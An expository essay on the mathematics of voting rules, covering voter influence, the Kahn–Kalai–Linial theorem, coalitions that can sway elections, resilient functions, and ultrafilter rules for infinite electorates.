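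Suppose 7,100 voters form 710 blocs of ten, and each votes by a fair coin flip. A given bloc is unanimous for "yes" with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The probability that no bloc is unanimous, so that "no" wins, is

(1 − 1/1,024)⁷¹⁰ ≈ 0.4997.

The rule is therefore almost exactly balanced. A voter is decisive only if the other nine members of the bloc all vote "yes" and no other bloc is unanimous. This has probability

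(1/512) × (1 − 1/1,024)⁷⁰⁹ ≈ 0.001.

Under majority rule with the same number of voters, the figure is about 0.009, so tribes makes each voter almost ten times weaker.

Yet any bloc of ten can force "yes", however the other 7,090 people vote. Forcing "no" takes one voter in every bloc, or 710 in all. The table shows the best result a coalition of each size can get if it chooses its members well and everyone else flips a coin.

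| Size of the coalition | Tribes, electing "yes" | Tribes, electing "no" | Majority, electing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 50.2% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 55% | 88% |
| 200 | 100% | 61% | 99% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 710 | 100% | 100% | almost 100% |

Tribes is much harder than majority to push towards "no" and much easier to push towards "yes". *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2014) describes the same asymmetry for large electorates. With blocs of the right size, about log n voters can secure "yes", but no coalition that grows more slowly than n/log n can make "no" much more likely.

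As with repeated majorities, the coalition's strength depends on where its members are placed. A hundred people picked at random are nearly all in different blocs. If they all vote "yes", they raise the chance that "yes" wins to only about 55%, compared with 88% under majority rule.

### What weak voters cost

Tribes is monotone, so, as under majority rule, nobody can gain by lying, but someone could buy or capture the votes of a bloc.

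Tribes is also very fragile against an attacker who sees every ballot before choosing which to change. Changing one ballot can overturn about 85% of coin-flip elections under tribes, compared with about 2% under majority rule. Heilman's theorem shows that majority rule is the hardest balanced rule to attack in this way. When "no" wins under tribes, some bloc nearly always has nine "yes" votes and a single "no", and changing that "no" reverses the result. Individual voters are still weak because, in a typical election that one ballot could change, only about eight of the 7,100 voters could change it. Such elections are rare under majority rule, but when one occurs, about half of the voters are decisive.

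Weak voters also make a rule slow to respond to public opinion. Suppose every voter's probability of voting "yes" rises slightly above one half. Under a monotone rule, the chance that "yes" wins then rises at a rate equal to the sum of the voters' chances of being decisive (Russo's formula). This sum is about 7 under tribes and 67 under majority rule, which Mossel shows has the largest sum of any monotone rule.

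If each voter chooses "yes" with probability 51%, "yes" wins about 57% of the time under the tribes rule and 95% under majority rule. At 55%, "yes" almost always wins under majority rule but still loses about one election in six under the tribes rule.

### Someone always has influence

Under any balanced rule, the voters' chances of being decisive add up to at least 1, so at least one voter's chance must be 1/n or more. A dictatorship has the smallest possible total, exactly 1, but one voter holds all of it. If a rule could share this total equally among 7,100 voters, each would be decisive in 0.014% of elections, about a seventh of the figure under the tribes rule.

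Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, showed in 1988 that no rule can do this in a large electorate. In the form that Bourgain and colleagues give, their theorem says that there is a constant c > 0 with the following property. Under any two-candidate rule with n voters, if "yes" wins with probability t in coin-flip elections, some voter is decisive with probability at least

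c × t(1 − t) × (log n)/n.

The theorem needs the factor t(1 − t) because a rule that nearly always elects the same candidate can give every voter very little influence. For a balanced rule the factor is 1/4, so the theorem improves on 1/n by a factor that grows like log n. Under the tribes rule with suitable blocs, every voter's influence is also of order (log n)/n, so the theorem's bound could be improved only by a constant factor.

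Mossel derives the theorem from an inequality that goes back to Michel Talagrand. Let Iᵢ be voter i's chance of being decisive. For a balanced rule, the inequality states that the sum over all voters of

Iᵢ / (1 + ln(1/Iᵢ))

is at least some positive constant. The denominator is large for weak voters, so a rule that makes everyone weak must have a larger total influence to compensate.

If some voter's influence is at least 1/√n, it already exceeds the theorem's bound in a large electorate. Otherwise, ln(1/Iᵢ) is more than half of ln n for every voter. Each term is then less than 2Iᵢ/ln n, so the influences add up to at least a constant times ln n, and the largest is at least a constant times (ln n)/n.

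The theorem concerns large n, and its constant matters a good deal in an electorate of ordinary size. With 7,100 voters, the constant in Mossel's proof gives a guarantee no stronger than the simple 1/n bound.

### Building a coalition one voter at a time

One influential voter poses little threat, since (log n)/n is tiny in a large electorate. But the theorem applies to every two-candidate rule, including the rule that remains after a vote is fixed, so a coalition can be built step by step. Suppose the rule is monotone and balanced, and the coalition wants "yes" to win.

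1. Recruit the most influential voter, who will now always vote "yes". If this voter is decisive with probability I, the chance of "yes" rises by I/2, because half of the time the voter would have chosen "yes" anyway.
2. The other voters now decide the election under a new rule, in which "yes" has a slightly better chance. By the theorem, one of them must be influential under this new rule. Recruit that voter too.
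3. Continue until the chance of "no" is below some small number ε.

Let u be the chance of "no" at some stage. "Yes" has a chance of at least one half throughout, so the next recruit is decisive with probability at least (c/2) × u × (log n)/n and lowers u by at least half of that. Each recruit therefore removes at least a fraction (c/4)(log n)/n of whatever chance "no" still has. After about

(4/c) × ln(1/(2ε)) × n/log n

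recruits, u is below ε. For any fixed ε, this number is of order n/log n, which is a vanishing fraction of the electorate.

Under the tribes rule, the procedure takes only ten steps. The first recruit doubles the influence of the other nine members of the same bloc, so the procedure picks every later recruit from that bloc too. Nine recruits raise the chance of "yes" to 75%, and the tenth makes it certain. A coalition that wants "no" must instead recruit from a new bloc each time, because a second "no" vote in the same bloc has no further effect.

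The same procedure can build a second coalition that nearly always secures "no". Together, the two coalitions can choose the winner in almost every election, and their combined size is still of order n/log n. Kahn and colleagues state that, under any balanced rule, the ballots of some vanishing fraction of the voters almost surely decide the result, whatever the other ballots are.

If the rule is not monotone, a coalition may need to see the other ballots to know which way to vote. The bound still holds, because one can rearrange any two-candidate rule into a monotone one with the same chance of "yes" without making any coalition stronger.

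### A rule that resists in both directions

Majority rule falls far short of this limit, since a coalition of a few times √n voters can nearly always choose the winner. Repeated majorities of three do somewhat better, but a well-placed coalition of about n^0.63 voters can force the result. Tribes reaches the limit against coalitions backing one candidate but fails badly against those backing the other. In 1993, Miklós Ajtai and Nathan Linial combined many copies of tribes into a rule that is strong against coalitions backing either candidate.

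A simplified version divides 999,999 voters at random into 76,923 blocs of 13. It then divides the same voters again at random, repeating this until there are about 8,300 groupings. Everyone votes once, and that vote counts in every grouping. "Yes" wins only if every grouping contains at least one bloc that is unanimous for "yes".

A bloc of 13 votes unanimously for "yes" with probability 1/8,192, so a grouping has about nine unanimous "yes" blocs on average. The chance that a grouping has none is about 1 in 12,000. With 8,300 groupings, the chance that at least one has none is close to a half, which makes the rule roughly balanced.

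Suppose 1,000 people want "no" and vote for it. In each grouping they can spoil at most 1,000 of the 76,923 blocs. This raises a grouping's chance of having no unanimous bloc from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 10,600, and the overall chance of "no" from 50% to about 54%. (This treats the groupings as independent, which is only approximately true.)

Suppose instead that the coalition wants "yes". Under plain tribes, 13 of its members could win by sitting in the same bloc. Under this rule, "yes" needs a unanimous bloc in every grouping, and people who share a bloc in one grouping are scattered in nearly all the others. The coalition can therefore raise the chance of "yes" to only about 54%, as it could for "no".

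Under majority rule, a bloc of 1,000 voters in a million raises its candidate's chance of winning to 84%, and a bloc of 5,000 practically always wins. Under the combined rule, a bloc of 5,000 can raise the chance of "no" only to about 72%.

This design resists coalitions of up to order n/(log n)² because two quantities grow like log n. The size of a bloc does, so each grouping has about n/log n blocs. The average number of unanimous blocs in a grouping does too, because it has to grow for all the groupings to succeed together half of the time. The chance that a particular bloc is unanimous is therefore about (log n)/(n/log n) = (log n)²/n. A coalition of k voters has members in at most k blocs of each grouping, so it rarely affects any unanimous bloc unless k is at least of order n/(log n)².

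A coalition can still force "no" under this design if it contains one person from every bloc of a single grouping. This takes 76,923 people here and on the order of n/log n in general.

Bourgain and colleagues point out that Ajtai and Linial's original rule is also not monotone. In some elections a vote for "yes" helps "no", so a single voter can gain by lying. Raghu Meka later found a monotone rule that resists coalitions equally well and gives no voter a reason to lie.

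### From random groupings to explicit ones

Ajtai and Linial proved that a suitable set of groupings exists by showing that a random choice is likely to work. Their proof doesn't identify a particular set, and there are too many possible coalitions to check a proposed set against each one. Computer scientists wanted an *explicit* rule, in which a short calculation determines who shares a bloc with whom.

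Rules that resist coalitions can help turn two weak sources of randomness into nearly fair random bits. An explicit rule by Eshan Chattopadhyay and David Zuckerman was a key part of a breakthrough on that problem. Meka's monotone rule, which followed soon afterwards, was also explicit.

*Resilient functions* (2024) gives a simpler explicit construction that resists coalitions of up to order n/(log n)². It is also better balanced, because the chance of "yes" differs from one half by at most n^(−c) for some positive constant c, which tends to zero as n grows. The difference could be a fixed amount, however large the electorate, under earlier explicit rules with the same resistance. The construction also works when voters flip biased coins.

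None of this closes the gap between the best known rule and the theorem's limit. The next table gives the three scales for two electorate sizes. It uses natural logarithms and ignores constants, so the figures show only how fast each quantity grows.

| Voters | √n (enough under majority rule) | n/(log n)² (Ajtai–Linial resists up to this order) | n/log n (enough under any balanced rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
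| 1 million | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5,200 (0.5%) | 72,000 (7.2%) |
| 1 billion | 32,000 (0.003%) | 2.3 million (0.2%) | 48 million (4.8%) |

*Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture notes, presents the problem as one of bribery and says that nobody knows whether Ajtai and Linial's rule is the best possible. A better rule might resist coalitions closer to n/log n, or a better theorem might show that somewhat smaller coalitions are always enough. Either way, the share of the electorate that a coalition needs tends to zero as n grows. Under a well-designed rule, that share can shrink like a power of 1/log n, which is slower than the 1/√n rate under majority rule.

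### When one direction is closed

The step-by-step argument assumes that each vote is a fair coin flip. Adding a decisive voter to the coalition can then shift the outcome toward either "yes" or "no" by the same amount, half of that voter's influence. This symmetry can break down when votes lean heavily one way.

*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a rule under which "yes" wins if at least one person votes for it. This is one of the "consensus" rules from the earlier discussion of indifferent voters. If there are 7,100 voters and each votes "yes" with probability 1/7,100, "no" wins about 37% of the time, so neither result is nearly certain.

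Any single voter can force "yes". But members of a coalition of 100 that wants "no" can only avoid voting "yes", and they were very unlikely to vote "yes" anyway. This raises the chance of "no" from 36.8% to 37.3%. To make "no" nearly certain, the coalition would need almost the whole electorate.

Every voter in this example is decisive with probability about 37%, far more than under majority rule. But nearly all of that influence is towards "yes", so high influence does not guarantee that a voter can help the side a coalition prefers.

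In such cases, one can at most hope to prove that a small coalition can secure at least one of the two results. Filmus and colleagues proved this for any electorate in which the votes are independent, even if each voter has a different probability of voting "yes". The coalition they find has size of order n(log log n)/log n, only slightly larger than in the coin-flip case.

Their proof treats two kinds of voter separately. For voters who are not too predictable, the older argument still works. Suppose instead that everyone is predictable and votes "yes" with probability at most 1/log n (the opposite case is the same with the labels exchanged). The coalition then consists of everyone who votes "yes" in any of a fixed number of imaginary elections. It has at most on the order of n/log n members, and Filmus and colleagues show that a coalition chosen this way can very probably secure one of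 the two results. They also extended the theorem to rules with any fixed number of possible winners, which required new ideas.

### Ballots with many options

So far, each ballot has had only two options. In 1992, Jean Bourgain and four colleagues, including Kahn, Kalai and Linial, extended the theorem about influential voters to ballots with any number of options. They also claimed that small coalitions could secure whichever result they wanted. Ehud Friedgut, then a graduate student, realised while preparing to present their paper in a seminar that one of its own examples disproved this claim.

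The example can also be built with rankings. Seven candidates can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Suppose 5,040 voters each choose a ranking at random, and A wins unless someone submits one particular forbidden ranking. A's chance of winning is again about 37%. Any one voter can prevent A from winning by submitting the forbidden ranking, but if 504 voters, a tenth of the electorate, promise not to submit it, A's chance rises only to 41%.

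In 2004 Friedgut conjectured that a vanishing fraction of the n voters can always secure at least one of the two results, however many options the ballot has. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026, in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, with a coalition of order n/√(log n), a bound that does not depend on the number of options.

One can begin by recruiting voters who can push the outcome towards "no", stopping when "no" is nearly certain or nobody left can push it much further. The second case is harder. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani showed that when the remaining voters have little combined power to help "no", a small coalition can nearly always secure "yes". To prove this, they encoded each ballot as a long list of yes-or-no entries, nearly all of them "no", and then applied a theorem by Hamed Hatami.

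Within weeks, Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, improved the bound to order n/(ε log n), where ε is the chance of failure. For any fixed ε, this is the same order as for ballots with two options. ChatGPT wrote the proof after Friedgut suggested which earlier results it might use.

The new argument starts without choosing whether to push the result toward "yes" or "no". Suppose someone bribes a small random share ρ of the voters and tells some to cast the ballot that most helps "yes" and the others to cast the ballot that most helps "no".

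- Gradually change the instructions from all "no" to all "yes". The chance that "yes" wins rises along the way, but by no more than 1 in total, so at some mixture of instructions it must be rising slowly.
- At that mixture, the voters' combined influence is at most 1/ρ. By a theorem that Friedgut proved in 1998, a rule with little combined influence depends almost entirely on a few voters. If those few all vote for the right side, the result is almost settled.
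- Now tell everyone who took a bribe to support that side too. This can only help it.

The coalition consists of the few important voters and the bribed voters. If ρ is a suitable multiple of 1/(ε log n), there are at most about √n important voters, and bribed voters account for nearly all the rest of the total. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani note that it is not known whether this bound is the best possible.

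### What follows for ranked ballots

These theorems apply to elections with more than two candidates if we ask only whether candidate A wins. Each ballot is one of m! rankings, where m is the number of candidates, and the two results are "A wins" and "A loses". If all rankings are equally likely, as under Impartial Culture, some coalition of order n/log n can nearly always elect A or nearly always stop A from winning. The theorem doesn't specify which, and stopping A doesn't determine who wins instead.

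When there are only a few candidates, small coalitions can be built either to elect a candidate or to block one. With three candidates, a voter has six possible rankings. Whenever the voter is decisive about A's victory, at least one of the six elects A and at least one doesn't, so recruiting that voter gives the coalition at least a sixth of the voter's influence, whether it wants A to win or lose. The step-by-step argument therefore works as before, with up to a few times as many recruits. If A has a reasonable chance of winning, a coalition of order n/log n can nearly always elect A, and another can nearly always stop A.

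With seven candidates, the guaranteed share falls to 1 in 5,040, and with ten it is less than 1 in 3 million, which makes the bound useless at any realistic number of voters. The new theorems are valuable because their bounds do not depend on the number of rankings, though they guarantee only one direction.

Under Impartial Culture, coalitions of about √n voters are enough to manipulate plurality, Borda and most other familiar rules. The theorems matter for rules that treat voters differently or group them into blocs, which one might have hoped would resist much larger coalitions.

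The results concern swaying an election rather than manipulating it, because a coalition that can elect A may not want to. Its members are chosen in the proofs for their influence, without considering their preferences, and under Impartial Culture with three candidates, about a third of them would be expected to rank A last.

### Why the other votes are random

Ben-Or and Linial studied how a group of computers could agree on a random bit when some of them might cheat. Each computer sends a message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into a result. The cheaters may wait until they have seen everyone else's messages, like a coalition that votes last. Honest computers choose at random because they are programmed to.

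Real voters may not choose "yes" and "no" with equal probability. If each of the 7,100 voters under tribes chose "yes" with probability 40%, "yes" would win only about 7% of the time, and a coalition that wanted "no" would have few results to change. A coalition that wanted "yes" would still need only ten members, since a full bloc can force that result however the others vote. But most of the coalitions in this section can't guarantee a result. They succeed in nearly all elections under a particular model of random voting, which real elections may not follow.

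The computers can also protect themselves by sending messages in several rounds, so that cheaters must commit themselves in one round before seeing the next. Filmus and colleagues cite protocols that resist any fixed share of cheaters below one half. The number of rounds grows extremely slowly with n. An ordinary election has only one round, so it can't use this defence.

Even when the other votes are random, a coalition may find it much easier to succeed almost always than every time. Bourgain and colleagues construct rules under which "yes" wins about half the time but no coalition of, say, 49% of the voters can guarantee a "yes". The rules give a veto to a huge number of small committees, each of which blocks "yes" if its members vote in one particular pattern. There are so many committees that every coalition of 49% has no members on at least one of them, and that committee will occasionally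 use its veto.

The chance of failure is at least n^(−C) for some constant C, which disproved Benny Chor's 1989 conjecture that a coalition of this size could make that chance exponentially small. Under any balanced rule, however, some coalition of about n/2 voters can force "yes" no matter how everyone else votes.

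## An infinite electorate: no coalition can manipulate, yet a negligible group decides

The results so far describe growing electorates, but some theorists assume infinitely many voters. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then fails, because even with three or more candidates, there are rules without a dictator that no coalition of any size can manipulate. Under these rules, however, some group with an arbitrarily small share of the electorate can force the result.

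### Why assume infinitely many voters?

Economists use infinite populations to model crowds in which no individual's actions affect the total. In 1964, Robert Aumann modeled a perfectly competitive market this way, with a continuum of traders, like the points on a line. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* (Laguzzi, 2020) cites Aumann's comparison with fluid mechanics, where treating a liquid as continuous can be more useful than following each particle.

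An infinite electorate can also represent all future generations, or a few people facing an uncertain future. Mihara (2001), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, imagines finitely many people who don't know which of infinitely many situations they are in, and counts each person in each situation as a separate voter. One person can then act as a coalition by misreporting for many situations at once, so a rule that is safe only from single voters offers little protection.

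Safety from single voters is also too easy to achieve. *Coalitionally strategyproof functions depend only on the most-preferred alternatives* (Mihara, 2000) gives an example with voters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A candidate qualifies if infinitely many voters rank them first and only finitely many rank them last. If exactly one candidate qualifies, they win. Otherwise, the winner is the alphabetically first candidate among those whom infinitely many voters rank first. One ballot can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no single voter can change the result.

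A coalition can manipulate this rule. Suppose the even-numbered voters rank A, B, C and the odd-numbered voters rank B, A, C. Both A and B qualify, so A wins alphabetically. If the odd-numbered voters all submit B, C, A instead, infinitely many ballots put A last, so only B qualifies and wins. With finitely many voters and unrestricted rankings, a rule that no individual can manipulate is also safe from coalitions, but this example shows that the same isn't true with infinitely many voters.

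### What makes a set of voters decisive

The rules that do resist coalitions rely on an *ultrafilter*, a consistent way of calling some sets of voters decisive. It has to meet three conditions:

- Of any set of voters and its complement (everyone else), exactly one is decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
- The overlap of two decisive sets is decisive.

With an odd number of voters, majorities meet the first two conditions but not the third. Among five voters, voters 1, 2 and 3 form a majority, and so do voters 3, 4 and 5, but the two groups share only voter 3, who is not a majority.

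The empty set can't be decisive. Every set contains it, so every set would then be decisive, which would break the first condition. Any two decisive sets therefore share at least one voter.

The ultrafilter rule elects the candidate whom a decisive set ranks first. With three candidates, there is always exactly one such candidate. The supporters of A, B and C form three groups with no members in common, so at most one group is decisive. If none were, the complements of all three would be decisive, and so would their overlap. But the overlap is empty, because every voter ranks one of the three first, and an empty set cannot be decisive. The same argument works for any finite number of candidates.

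No coalition can manipulate this rule. Suppose A wins an honest vote and every member of a coalition prefers B to A. A's supporters form a decisive set, and none of them belongs to the coalition, because A is their favourite. They still rank A first whatever the coalition does, so A still wins.

### Why a finite electorate has a dictator

That proof works for an electorate of any size, but with finitely many voters the rule is a dictatorship. If we split a decisive set in two, exactly one part is decisive. (If the first part isn't, its complement is, and so is the overlap of that complement with the original set, which is the second part.) In an electorate of 100,000, we can start with everyone, split the set in half, and keep the decisive half each time. After at most 17 splits, the decisive set is a single voter, whose favourite always wins.

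In an infinite electorate, the halving need not end. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter *free* if no single voter is decisive. No finite set is decisive either, because repeatedly halving it would lead to a decisive voter. In 1977, Pazner and Wesley used free ultrafilters to prove that every infinite electorate has a rule with no dictator that no coalition can manipulate, even if voters may hold any ranking.

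Under such a rule, no finite group can even change the result. Suppose a million voters change their ballots. Those million voters are not a decisive set, so everyone else is. The members of this set who originally ranked the winner first also form a decisive set, and they still rank the winner first.

### One voter in a thousand

Grouping the numbered voters by the last three digits of their numbers gives 1,000 groups, each containing one voter in every thousand. By the same reasoning as for the candidates' supporters, exactly one group is decisive. If that group is the voters whose numbers end in 357, a candidate they all rank first wins, even if everyone else ranks another candidate first.

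The other 99.9% have no influence even when the 357 group is divided. If its members split into factions supporting different candidates, exactly one faction is decisive, and its favourite wins.

Using the last six digits reduces the decisive group to one voter in a million, and more digits reduce it further. For every ε above zero, some group with a share below ε decides every election.

*Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) reached this conclusion for a related problem. Kenneth Arrow had studied rules that combine voters' rankings into one ranking for society. He required that society rank A above B whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how voters rank those two. With at least three candidates and finitely many voters, only dictatorships meet both requirements. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that when the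 electorate is infinite, some rules without a dictator also meet them.

Kirman and Sondermann proved that the decisive sets under any rule that meets Arrow's two requirements form an ultrafilter. They then considered an electorate without indivisible members, in which any group can be divided into groups with smaller shares. As Litak (2018) explains in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, they argued that dictatorship in such an electorate should mean control by an arbitrarily small group, and that Fishburn's rules are dictatorial in this sense.

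For each of these rules, they also described an "invisible dictator", an ideal point added to the set of voters. In *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Noguchi (2010) describes these points as idealised dictators that visible ones can approximate. In the numbered electorate, each extra digit narrows the decisive group, as if reading a dictator's number from right to left, but the digits never end and no voter is decisive alone.

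How small a group is depends on how we measure it. Chichilnisky and Heal (1997), in *Social choice with infinite populations*, consider electorates in which the voters' weights have a finite total. Suppose voter 1 has half of the weight, voter 2 a quarter, voter 3 an eighth, and so on. The voters after voter 20 together have only about a millionth of the total weight, but they decide every election, because the first 20 voters are a finite group and so have no power.

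### Safe because power is concentrated

Mihara proved that no rule can resist coalitions without concentrating power like this if there are at least three candidates, each candidate can win and voters may hold any ranking. If no coalition can manipulate the rule, the sets of voters that can force any result they like must form an ultrafilter, and the rule must elect the candidate whom every voter in one of those sets ranks first.

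Mihara's proof divides the infinite electorate into a few blocs and uses only elections in which the members of each bloc vote alike. The blocs then act like the voters in a finite election. Since no coalition can manipulate the rule, no bloc can gain by lying, so by the finite Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one bloc must be a dictator. Mihara then shows that this bloc can still force a result when voters in the other blocs disagree among themselves, and when its own members agree only on their first choice.

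*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* contains a similar result for finite electorates, where an ultrafilter means a dictator.

These rules resist manipulation because the voters who could change the winner already have their favourite, and those who want a different winner cannot change it. Majority rule between two candidates is also safe from every coalition, but it doesn't concentrate power. With three or more candidates and unrestricted rankings, a rule that is safe from every coalition must concentrate power.

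### A rule that nobody can write down

One objection is that a rule based on a free ultrafilter exists only in a very abstract sense. Eastaugh (2023) explains in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* that the usual axioms of set theory do not prove that free ultrafilters exist unless they include some form of the axiom of choice. This axiom allows infinitely many arbitrary choices without a procedure for making them. Pazner and Wesley's proof therefore shows that a suitable rule exists but doesn't identify one that an election official could apply.

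Litak argues that economists should not rely on such results, and supports this with a game. Two players take turns choosing finite groups of voters not yet chosen. The first player wins if all the voters she has chosen form a decisive set. Under a free ultrafilter, neither player can have a winning strategy, because the other could adapt it and win too. The second player can copy the first player's strategy by leaving out the voters taken on the opening move, since finitely many voters never affect whether a set is decisive. The first player can copy the second player's strategy by pretending that the opponent opened by choosing nobody, and by also picking up unchosen voters one at a time so that everyone is eventually chosen. But the axiom of determinacy implies that one player has a winning strategy in every game of this kind. If we adopt that axiom instead of the axiom of choice, free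 ultrafilters on a numbered electorate don't exist, and every rule of Arrow's kind has a dictator again.

Litak doesn't propose replacing one axiom with the other, but thinks that economists should use only principles compatible with both. Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, agree that they should rely on the axiom of choice as little as possible, but doubt that this test is the right one. Both axioms imply that a certain uncountable set has a free ultrafilter, which therefore passes the test, yet it is not clear why economists should find it more acceptable than one on a numbered electorate. (Litak acknowledges that the test is imperfect.)

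Fatalini and Serafin compare how much of the axiom of choice different results require. They show that proving a rule of Arrow's kind exists for infinitely many numbered voters requires strictly more of the axiom than proving a complete ranking of policies exists for infinitely many generations. This holds even if the ranking must favour any policy that helps some generations and harms none, and must ignore swaps among finitely many generations.

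### Mihara's describable coalitions

A more direct reply is to construct a rule, which Mihara does by considering only coalitions that someone could describe. A written language has only countably many sentences, so we can list all the describable coalitions. The list must include every finite coalition, the complement of any coalition on it, and the union and overlap of any two.

We then go through the list in order. We accept a coalition as decisive if it and all the coalitions accepted so far have infinitely many voters in common, and otherwise reject it. Suppose the list begins like this:

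| Coalition | Voters it has in common with all those accepted so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | All even numbers | Accept |
| Prime numbers | Only voter 2 | Reject |
| Multiples of 3 | All multiples of 6 | Accept |
| Numbers above one million | All multiples of 6 above one million | Accept |

The procedure never accepts a finite coalition, so there is no dictator. It also accepts exactly one of any coalition and its complement, because the coalitions accepted so far always have infinitely many voters in common. It can't accept both, since they share no voters, and it can't reject both, since dividing an infinite set in two leaves at least one infinite part. Mihara shows that the other two conditions also hold, so the accepted coalitions form a free ultrafilter on the list.

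The resulting rule applies only to elections in which each candidate's supporters form a describable coalition. In those elections, no coalition can manipulate it, even one that is not on the list.

The rule's behaviour depends on which coalitions are describable. The smallest possible list of these contains only the finite coalitions and their complements. The rule then covers only elections in which all but finitely many voters have the same favourite, and that favourite wins. No small group has special power, because the list doesn't include groups such as the voters whose numbers end in 357. If the list includes every set that a computer program can recognise, it contains all thousand groups defined by the last three digits of voters' numbers, and exactly one of them is decisive.

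The order of the list also matters. In the example, the even numbers come before the primes. If the primes came first, the procedure would accept them and reject the even numbers. The primes would then decide every election, even though their share of the first n voters tends to zero as n grows.

A result by Eastaugh partly answers the objection about the axiom of choice. For a countable society with countably many coalitions and possible elections, Fishburn's theorem requires no stronger axioms than some standard theorems of analysis, such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem that every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence.

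But a computer cannot apply every rule that can be defined. No program can determine in every case whether two describable sets have infinitely many voters in common. Mihara had already shown that, in Arrow's setting, no program can carry out a non-dictatorial rule if the coalitions are those that a program can recognise. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gets around this by giving the program an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can.

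### Unequal voters

Ultrafilter rules also treat voters unequally. Suppose the odd-numbered voters support A and the even-numbered voters support B. One of the two sets is decisive, say the even-numbered voters, so B wins. If voter 1 swaps ballots with voter 2, voter 3 with voter 4, and so on, A wins instead. A rule that treated all voters alike would give the same result before and after the swap.

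Perfect equality is arguably too strict a requirement for an infinite electorate. We can match the voters whose numbers end in 0 one to one with all the other voters, because both sets are infinite. A rule that had to ignore every rearrangement of ballots therefore couldn't distinguish an election where nine in ten voters choose A from one where only one in ten do. For this reason, Fey (2002), in *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population*, considers three versions of equal treatment and adopts a more limited one to extend majority rule to infinite electorates.

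This reply fails for the ultrafilter rule. In the odd-and-even example, each ballot moves only one place, and half the voters support each candidate both before and after the swap, yet the winner changes. Rearranging the ballots of finitely many voters never changes the result, but that is because finitely many ballots never affect it at all.

### Large finite electorates

The economist Werner Hildenbrand, who also studied infinite economies, thought they were interesting only for what they show about large finite ones. Aumann's results pass this test because they are approximately true of large finite markets. Kirman and Sondermann asked whether the same is true of Fishburn's result and concluded that it is not.

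Pazner and Wesley's result does not carry over to finite electorates, however large, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any finite number of voters. Plurality does become harder for a single voter to manipulate as a balanced electorate grows, but that is a different effect, because coalitions of about √n voters can still manipulate it and no fixed group decides the outcome.

The infinite case therefore provides no estimate of how many voters could manipulate a real election, and no evidence that a small group controls elections under ordinary rules. It also offers no way to avoid dictatorship in a large finite electorate. Chichilnisky and Heal construct an ultrafilter rule that follows the limit of the voters' preferences along the list, if there is a limit. In a finite electorate, the rule would follow the last voter, who would be a dictator. An infinite list has no last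 voter, but they show that the rule is still a limit of dictatorial rules.

The concentration of power does carry over to finite groups. In Mihara's interpretation, each voter is a person in one of infinitely many possible situations. Suppose there are a million people, and each person's ranking stays the same across all situations. The infinite electorate then splits into a million blocs, one for each person. Exactly one bloc is decisive, so the person it belongs to is a dictator.

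Letting people's rankings depend on the situation avoids this only if at least one person can distinguish infinitely many kinds of situation. Otherwise, the decisive bloc is one person in one kind of situation, and that person's ranking there determines the result.
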